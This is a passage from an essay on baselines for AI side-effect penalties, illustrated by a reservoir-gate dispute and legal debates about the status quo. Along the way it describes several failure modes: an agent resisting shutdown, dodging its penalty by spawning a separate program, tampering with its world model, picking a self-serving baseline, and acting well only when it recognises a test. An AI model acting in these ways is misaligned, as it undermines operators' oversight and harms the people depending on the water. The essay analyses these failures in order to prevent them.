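The bonus also falls when somebody else removes an option, which gives the agent a reason to interfere. The paper shows how strong this incentive can be in a world with only two states, which we can think of as a meal before and after someone eats it. The person will eat the meal unless the agent stops them, and eating it can't be undone. With γ at 0.99, the agent will stop them unless the next task is at least 100 times as likely to require the second state as the first.

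To solve this, the researchers imagine a second agent that takes only the default action during the current task and then receives the same future task. The real agent earns its bonus only after both agents have reached the goal, so the slower one determines the size of the bonus. If the second agent could never reach the goal because the person had eaten the food, the real agent gains nothing by saving the food.

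This solution brings back the inaction counterfactual, because someone has to specify what the idle agent does. Krakovna and colleagues leave that choice outside the scope of their paper.

### Counting only the options that the AI removed

In a world without chance events, the corrected bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues had proposed earlier:

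d_RR(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) · Σ max( R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0 )

S is the set of all possible states, |S| is the number of them, and R is reachability, as in the unreachability measure. If the agent has made a state easier to reach than it would be from the baseline, the difference is negative and the formula replaces it with zero.

The baseline matters here only because the formula discards the gains. Turner and colleagues show this indirectly when they rewrite their own objective to include a comparison with doing nothing:

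R̄(s_i) − (c/(1 − c)) · E[ V*(s_i^∅) − V*(s_i) ]

The state s_i^∅ is the inaction counterfactual at step i. The agent cannot change V*(s_i^∅), so subtracting it lowers every policy's score equally and leaves the best policy the same. Any definition of doing nothing would therefore give the same behavior, including the same interference. If a formula ignores gains, as relative reachability does, the agent no longer benefits from creating more options than the baseline would have had, and the designer's choice of baseline affects what the agent does. Turner and colleagues call choosing a baseline and deciding whether to count gains "more of an art than a science".

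In the reservoir example, suppose the council might want three things in week 30: at least 45 units in reserve, a living ordinary crop, and a living thirsty crop that some farmers planted after the second increase. The ordinary crop needs an outflow of 4 throughout the wait, and the thirsty crop needs 5. The last two columns apply the same formula to these three options, counting each as available or lost.

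| Outflow, weeks 20 to 30 | 45 units in reserve | Ordinary crop | Thirsty crop | Penalty if the default is 4 | Penalty if the default is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Lost | Alive | Alive | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | Available | Alive | Lost | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | Available | Lost | Lost | 1/3 | 2/3 |

No setting keeps all three options open. Without a baseline, 4 and 5 tie because each keeps two open. With a baseline, the AI incurs no penalty for choosing whichever of the two the operator has called the default. The measure correctly rules out the cut to 2, which would ruin crops that people had good reason to expect to harvest, but it can't settle the dispute over 4 and 5.

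The baseline still keeps the AI from interfering with other people. With the gate at 4, the reservoir would hold 46 units in week 30. If a farmer upstream diverted two of them, the reserve would fall below 45, so an AI that counted options without a baseline would try to stop the farmer. An AI with a default of 4 would compare the real reservoir with an imagined one where the gate stays at 4. The farmer takes two units from both, so the AI would gain nothing by stopping the farmer.

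### When an AI can do without a baseline

If the dispute were about whether to demolish the dam, the AI could wait without asking what the status quo was, because leaving the dam standing would keep both rulings possible. The stay of execution works nearly the same way. In such cases, the AI only needs to know which decisions the council might make.

The reservoir case is harder because each setting destroys something, and counting the remaining options doesn't help much because the count depends on how we list them. An outflow of 5 would seem to keep more options open if we listed each farmer's thirsty crop separately, but an outflow of 4 would if we listed every water level between 37 and 46 units. The council could help by naming the rulings it was seriously considering before the wait began, but it would still have to say what the AI should do if no setting kept them all possible.

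Compensation could make some losses easier to accept. Farmers who wanted an outflow of 5 could put up money to buy replacement water, and the council could then treat the extra release as repairable. Brooks cites Ofer Grosskopf and Barak Medina's objection that compensation often changes only who bears a loss. If no replacement water were for sale, the farmers' money would not refill the reservoir.

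An AI that protects whatever would be hardest to replace also gives people a reason to acquire such things. A farmer who wants the outflow to stay at 5 can plant trees that will die without it. To discourage this, the AI would need a date after which new plantings no longer counted. If the AI went back to 4, a farmer who planted in week 18 and one who planted in week 22 would both lose their trees by week 30, but the first relied on a setting that nobody had yet challenged, while the second already knew about the dispute.

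## Which baseline counts as the status quo when the world keeps changing?

An AI that tries to keep options open still needs a default when every gate setting destroys something, so we have to compare the baselines directly. The table shows how an AI in week 20 would respond to each source of change if it cared only about staying on its baseline. Two of the four baselines have more than one row because they can be read in more than one way. The last uncontested state can mean a water level or a gate setting, and the inaction counterfactual can start in week 0 with the gate at 3 or in week 16 with the outflow of 4 that people had accepted.

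| Baseline | Weather | Other people's actions | The AI's earlier actions | The AI's present actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state, level of 100 | Counteracts it | Counteracts them | Reverses all their effects | Shuts the gate |
| Last uncontested level, 78 | Counteracts it | Counteracts them | Reverses their effects since week 16 | Releases little or nothing until the level is 78 |
| Inaction counterfactual from week 0 | Accepts it | Accepts them, but may interfere to close a gap | Reverses both increases and recovers the water | Brings total releases down to 3 a week since week 0 |
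| Inaction counterfactual from week 16 | Accepts it | Accepts them, but may interfere to close a gap | Reverses the disputed increase and recovers the water | Brings total releases down to 4 a week since week 16 |
| Last uncontested gate setting, 4 | Accepts it | Accepts them | Ends the disputed increase without recovering the water | Releases 4 a week |
| Stepwise inaction, usual default | Accepts it | Accepts them | Accepts them all | Leaves the gate at 5 |

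Under the two fixed levels, all lost water counts the same, whatever the cause. The other baselines change with the weather and differ mainly in how much of its own past behavior the AI is responsible for.

A commenter on Vika's post suggested another baseline, the world as it is at the moment of acting. Alex Turner replied that he liked this baseline but expected it to give an agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. The agent is running now and could keep running, so letting someone switch it off would count as a large loss of what it can achieve. That makes the baseline a poor choice for an AI that the council might replace. Measuring only the water level would avoid this problem, but the AI would then hold the level at 66, which has the same drawbacks as holding it at 78.

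### When the inflow halves

So far the inflow has stayed at 2 units a week. Suppose it falls to 1 in week 25 and stays there, so the ten-week wait brings 15 units instead of 20.

| What the AI holds to | Delivered, steady inflow | Delivered, drought | Level in week 30, steady inflow | Level in week 30, drought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of 100 (out of reach) | 0 | 0 | 86 | 81 |
| Level of 78 | 8 | 3 | 78 | 78 |
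| Inaction counterfactual from week 0 | 16 | 16 | 70 | 65 |
| Inaction counterfactual from week 16 | 36 | 36 | 50 | 45 |
| Gate at 4 from week 20 | 40 | 40 | 46 | 41 |
| Gate left at 5 | 50 | 50 | 36 | 31 |

To see why, let Q be the total inflow during the wait and U the amount users receive. The level in week 30 is

L_30 = 66 + Q − U

If the AI must finish at a fixed level X, then U = 66 + Q − X. Every unit missing from Q is also missing from U, so users bear the whole shortage. An AI aiming for 100 would already have cut them off completely, so the shortage would leave the reservoir lower instead.

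The imagined reservoir whose gate stayed at 3 since week 0 would hold 50 + Q units in week 30, because the drought affects it too. Setting this equal to the actual level gives U = 16 for any Q. By the same reasoning, deliveries are fixed at 36 if the imagined inaction starts in week 16. With the gate at 4 or 5, deliveries don't depend on the inflow as long as water remains.

Holding the level at 78 is even harder if the AI doesn't foresee the drought. If it had planned to release 8 units evenly over the ten weeks, it would have released 4 by week 25. Even if it then shut the gate for the remaining five weeks, the reservoir would end at 77.

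The figures would be the same if a farmer upstream began diverting one unit a week in week 25. An AI that held the level at 78 would then make up for the farmer's diversion by giving users downstream less water.

Letting the baseline move with the weather doesn't save any water, though. With the gate at 4 and the inflow at 1, the reservoir loses 3 units a week and runs dry in week 44. Users get their full supply during the wait, but this harms the fish and anyone who needs water later.

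The figure of 41 also assumes that the accepted practice was to release 4 units regardless of the weather, but the records don't show whether it was. If the AI had been releasing the inflow plus 2, users would receive 35 units in the drought and the reservoir would end at 46. If it had been releasing twice the inflow, users would receive 30, losing 10 units because of a 5-unit shortage, and the reservoir would end at 51. So people who agree to restore the old practice may still disagree about who should bear the shortage in a drought.

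### Is any baseline neutral?

The council might hope that one of these baselines favors nobody. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein attacked a similar hope in his 1993 book *The Partial Constitution*. He criticized what he called status quo neutrality, the habit of taking existing property, income and legal rights as the baseline for judging what government does. *Of Gnarled Pegs and Round Holes*, Bennett's 1994 review of the book, quotes him as saying that people who think this way assume that "respect for the status quo signals neutrality" and that departing from it is partisan.

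Sunstein objects that the existing distribution is a product of government. Courts and legislatures created the rules of ownership and could have created different ones. A government that leaves the distribution alone is therefore still making a choice, and it owes people a reason, just as it would for a change.

In an earlier article, Sunstein applied this idea to the early twentieth-century Supreme Court, which struck down minimum-wage and maximum-hours laws. On his account, the judges treated the common law as part of nature and government inaction as the baseline. David Bernstein's *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* disputes the historical claims behind this account. Sunstein's objection to treating inaction as neutral could still be right even if those judges reasoned differently.

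His critique applies most directly to the inaction counterfactual. What would have happened without the AI depends partly on choices people had already made. Somebody had set a gate at 3, and contracts entitled some people to water but left out the villagers downstream. A villager could reasonably ask why an AI should protect that arrangement.

Bennett finds Sunstein's alternative unclear. Sunstein wants every question of entitlement to be decided by reasons but doesn't say what makes a reason good enough. He also defends private property, because it lets people plan and protects them from the whims of the state. And he proposes much heavier regulation for broadcasters than for newspapers, which Bennett attributes to respect for the existing difference between them. Bennett argues that nobody could rely on anything if officials had to reweigh all existing rights whenever they considered a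 new measure.

That worry is stronger for an AI, because an AI that had to justify the outflow from first principles in week 20 would be doing the council's job. Under Sunstein's argument, the people who choose a baseline have a duty to defend their choice, but this doesn't permit the AI to replace their baseline with a fairer one of its own.

### The pull of the current setting

People may also prefer an arrangement just because it is the current one. Bostrom and Ord call this preference status quo bias when it is a mistake, and review some of the evidence for it in *The Reversal Test* (2006).

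In one study, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could then swap. About 90 percent kept what they had, although roughly half had probably received the item they liked less. The students may have grown attached to their gifts, which wouldn't be irrational. The results of a study of hypothetical investments are harder to explain that way. Some participants chose among several investments with no status quo, while others read that much of the money was already in one of them. Each investment was much more popular when the researchers described it as the existing one.

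A survey of Californian electricity customers is closer to the reservoir case. Researchers asked one group with reliable service and another with frequent failures to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the first group, 60.2 percent chose the combination they already had and 5.7 percent chose the other group's. In the second, 58.3 percent chose the combination they already had and 5.8 percent chose the first group's. Customers weren't assigned to their service at random, so some of this preference for what they had may reflect differences in what they needed.

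Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias. Someone who thinks that both raising and lowering a quantity would be bad needs to explain why its present value happens to be about the best one. They applied the test to human intelligence, but it also works for an outflow. A user who opposes both 5 and 3 should be able to explain why 4 is better than either.

The user may have a good answer, such as having planted a crop that needs 4. The test only shifts the burden of proof, and Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord missed a way to meet it. He also thinks the test is useful in fewer situations than they supposed.

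An AI that returns to 4 while it waits doesn't have to believe that 4 is best, so it can follow the rule without being biased. The council members are more likely to be biased, because they have to decide which outflow is best. After ten more weeks at 5, some may prefer 5 because everyone is used to it. Their staff could help by listing the possible outflows without labeling any of them "the status quo".

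Wording can also suggest a baseline. Bostrom and Ord mention that credit card companies lobbied to have shops call the difference between cash and card prices a cash discount, not a card surcharge. Similarly, going from 5 to 4 sounds like a cut if the baseline is 5, and like the end of an unapproved increase if the baseline is 4.

### How the default changes a bargain

The waiting baseline can influence the outcome even if nobody is biased. Suppose the water users and the anglers try to settle before the council meets, and they are considering two packages. In package A, the outflow stays at 5 and the users pay to restock the reservoir with fish. In package B, the outflow goes back to 4 and the anglers help pay for a canal that leaks less.

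The table shows how much each side gains compared with what it gets while the dispute continues. If the gate is at 5 instead of 4 during the wait, the users gain 3 points and the anglers lose 3.

| Package | Gains if the gate waits at 4 (users, anglers) | Product | Gains if the gate waits at 5 (users, anglers) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 2 | 20 | 7, 5 | 35 |
| B | 6, 4 | 24 | 3, 7 | 21 |

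The Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula from game theory, picks the agreement with the largest product of gains. It picks B if the AI keeps the gate at 4 during the talks and A if the AI keeps it at 5, even though the packages and the people are the same.

Real negotiators don't follow this formula exactly, but a side that likes the interim arrangement can more easily refuse offers. An operator might therefore choose a setting that both sides dislike, to give them a reason to settle, but that would favor the anglers, because a farmer whose crop needs water in week 24 can't hold out as long as an angler can.

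### Legitimate without being neutral

Even if no baseline is neutral, there can be good reasons to follow one. People accept election rules that help some parties more than others, partly because those rules were in place before anyone knew the votes. Likewise, before the AI started work, the council could hear from users, anglers and villagers and then vote on a rule for what the AI should do with the gate during any later dispute.

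It matters whether the baseline is chosen before a dispute starts, because at that point people don't know which side they will be on. Someone who objects to an increase this year may want one next year, and a rule that restores the previous setting would help them in the first case and hinder them in the second. Once a dispute has started, everyone can work out which baseline favors them, so choosing a baseline partly means choosing a side.

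Writing the rule in advance also helps the council avoid a hurried decision. In the U.S. Supreme Court's Idaho case, Justice Neil Gorsuch complained that sweeping emergency orders tend to push judges into "rushed, high-stakes, low-information decisions". A council that first considered the gate in week 20, with crops already in the ground, would face a similar decision.

This reply seems right to me, but it doesn't fully answer Sunstein. The people at the first hearing will know some of their interests, since a farmer with a shallow well already expects to suffer most in a drought. Some of the people affected later won't have been there. A rule that always restores the earlier setting also favors people who are content with how things are, even if everyone agreed to it. A fair vote is a good reason to follow the rule for ten weeks, but a much weaker reason to follow it for three years while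 conditions change.

### A combined baseline

Nobody designed the published impact measures for a dispute like this one, but their parts can be combined. The following combination is a new construction, not a published proposal, and nobody has tested it. It uses the last uncontested practice as the default action inside a stepwise comparison. If π(s_t) is the outflow that the practice prescribes in week t, the baseline level for the next week is

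L_t + q_t − π(s_t)

and the AI's penalty that week is β · |u_t − π(s_t)|. The closest precedent is Turner's suggestion, in a comment under Vika's post, to use a simple trained policy as the default.

If the practice is to release 4 units, an AI that avoids the penalty leaves 46 units in week 30, or 41 in the drought. This keeps the stepwise baseline's protection against interference and offsetting but removes the advantage of acting first.

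The combination also handles small steps better. Suppose the AI starts at 4 and adds 0.1 in each of the ten weeks. The ordinary stepwise baseline would penalize it by only β in total. With the combination, the default stays at 4 instead of following the gate, so the weekly penalties grow from 0.1β to 1β and add up to 5.5β, matching the 5.5 extra units of water the AI has released.

But the penalty won't stop the AI from going to 5 every week if it earns more than β for supplying one more unit. During a dispute, the operator may do better to block the gate from opening beyond 4 and let an official lift the block in an emergency.

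Naiff and Goel describe earlier work showing that an agent can escape some limits on its power by creating a second agent whose actions don't count as its own. The reservoir's AI could get around the penalty in a similar way, by setting up a program that opens a separate valve. The following week's comparison would begin with that program already running, so the water would leave in both the real world and the imagined one. The operator should treat anything the AI sets up as part of the AI.

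### Harm that is still on its way

A stepwise comparison gives the AI no reason to repair damage it has already set in motion, even with a better default. Suppose the stronger flow in weeks 16 to 20 undercut a footbridge, which will collapse in week 27 unless someone shores it up. By week 20, the default already includes the collapse.

We could add a separate duty for such cases. An engineer would make two forecasts, both with an outflow of 4 from week 20. One would start from the actual state in week 20, and the other from the state there would have been if the AI had kept the outflow at 4 since week 16. Anything bad that appears only in the first forecast is probably the AI's doing. Here, that would be the collapsed bridge and the 4 missing units of water.

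The AI should have the bridge repaired, but the missing water could only be replaced by taking it from the users. So the AI should correct its own delayed harms unless this would take away something that people had under the accepted practice. It would report the 4 missing units and let the council decide what to do about them.

Naiff and Goel's distinction between recent, temporary effects and older changes gives some support for this limit. They don't propose a way to tell the two apart, and a fixed number of weeks wouldn't always work, because people can come to rely on some changes within days.

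If the council did want the 4 units back, the form of the penalty would affect how the AI recovered them. Under a penalty on the distance from the baseline each week, the AI would tend to shut the gate for a whole week and then resume releasing 4 units a week. Naiff and Goel describe penalizing the change in distance from one step to the next instead, γ · d_(t+1) − d_t. When the AI adds up these penalties with the usual discounting, the intermediate distances cancel and only the final one affects its choices. It could then spread the recovery over ten weeks by releasing 3.6 units a week. But it could also drain the reservoir in week 22 and refill it later, as long as the final level matched the baseline, so the operator would need separate limits for the weeks in between.

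People can still disagree about what counts as harm under this duty. If the extra flow has created a wetland, birdwatchers may want to keep it and the owner of the flooded field may not. Somebody also has to pay for the bridge. An AI that is allowed to act whenever it finds a harm has a reason to find one, so an engineer should confirm each case.

### Review dates for long waits

In the Idaho case, Kavanaugh observed that a final ruling on a new law often takes one to three years or longer. The reservoir couldn't last that long, because with an inflow of 2 and an outflow of 4 it would run dry in week 53. An instruction to continue the accepted practice until the council decides is therefore safe only if the council decides soon.

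A review date would help. For example, the practice could expire after ten weeks or when the level reached 50, whichever came first. In the drought, the level would reach 50 in week 27, three weeks before the council's planned decision. The council or an official would then set an outflow for the next period, and that choice would not bind the final ruling.

Naiff and Goel suggest a related compromise in which an agent chooses a whole plan for a fixed number of steps instead of a single action. The baseline is what would happen if the agent did nothing from the start of that period. Within the period, the agent has an incentive to undo its own effects, which can be good or bad. The comparison can miss effects that appear after the period ends. Vika also considers computing a single penalty at the start by comparing a forecast of the agent's plan with a forecast of inaction.

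For the reservoir, the AI could submit its plan for the next ten weeks at every review, with a forecast for a few months beyond that. People could then object before the AI moved the gate. The plan would have to be specific enough to check, since "respond appropriately to conditions" could cover almost anything.

The length of the review period is also a compromise. If weekly reviews each reset the baseline to the current state, small changes could again add up, unless the council also kept a running total of changes since the original date. If the reviews were two years apart, farmers would plant and sell several crops under an arrangement that was supposed to be temporary.

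The council also has to say what happens if it misses a review. If the old practice continues, the side that likes it will try to delay the meeting, and if the AI switches to releasing only what flows in, the other side will try to delay it. Requiring someone outside the council to set the outflow after a missed review would weaken both incentives, although the parties might then argue about who that person should be.

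### Who sets the baseline?

The company that operates the AI is in a poor position to set the baseline alone if it earns money from every unit it sells. The council has a better claim because it will make the final decision, at least if the people affected can take part in its proceedings. If the council owns the farms, its claim is weak too, and a regulator or court should approve the rule.

In the Idaho case, the U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed about whether the Court should normally leave interim orders to the lower courts. Kavanaugh argued that it shouldn't, because whether an important law applies for several years is itself a major question. By the same reasoning, the council should set the interim outflow itself rather than leave it to the operator as a technical detail. It could still delegate daily adjustments within clear limits.

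A council might not need to set the same baseline for everyone. Gorsuch argued that an interim order should burden the other side no more than necessary to protect the people who sued. If the reservoir supplied two canals and only one canal's users had objected to an increase in its flow, the AI could restore that canal's old flow and leave the other alone. This wouldn't work if the objection were about the reservoir's level, because everyone shares it.

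### Keeping the AI from choosing its favorite

In the drought table, deliveries during the wait range from 0 to 50 units. An AI rewarded for supplying water would prefer stepwise inaction with its usual default, while one rewarded for keeping the reservoir full would prefer the starting state. If the AI can choose the baseline after the dispute begins, it can get almost any result and call it the status quo.

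The operator should therefore record the rule and the date that apply to each kind of dispute before deployment, somewhere the AI can't edit. If the rule is unclear, the AI should ask the responsible official and use the agreed fallback until it gets an answer. It could also report what the other baselines would require, so people can see how much the choice matters.

Specifying which baseline to use isn't enough if the AI supplies the numbers. Naiff and Goel note that Armstrong and Levinstein's coarse-feature measure assumes an agent won't tamper with its own model of the world to make its impact look smaller. The combined baseline needs fewer estimates than the inaction counterfactual, because an outsider can calculate the prescribed outflow from a written rule and a measured inflow. It is still open to abuse if the rule leaves room for interpretation, as the deliveries of 40, 35 and 30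 units show.

The operator could also adapt Bostrom and Ord's test to check the AI for favoritism. It would run two simulations with the same history, except that the disputed change raised the outflow from 4 to 5 in one and lowered it from 4 to 3 in the other. An AI that follows the last uncontested practice should go back to 4 both times. If the AI goes back to 4 only when that means releasing more water, it is choosing the baseline for its result. An AI that recognizes the simulation could behave well only for the test, so the operator should also compare its decisions in real disputes over several years.
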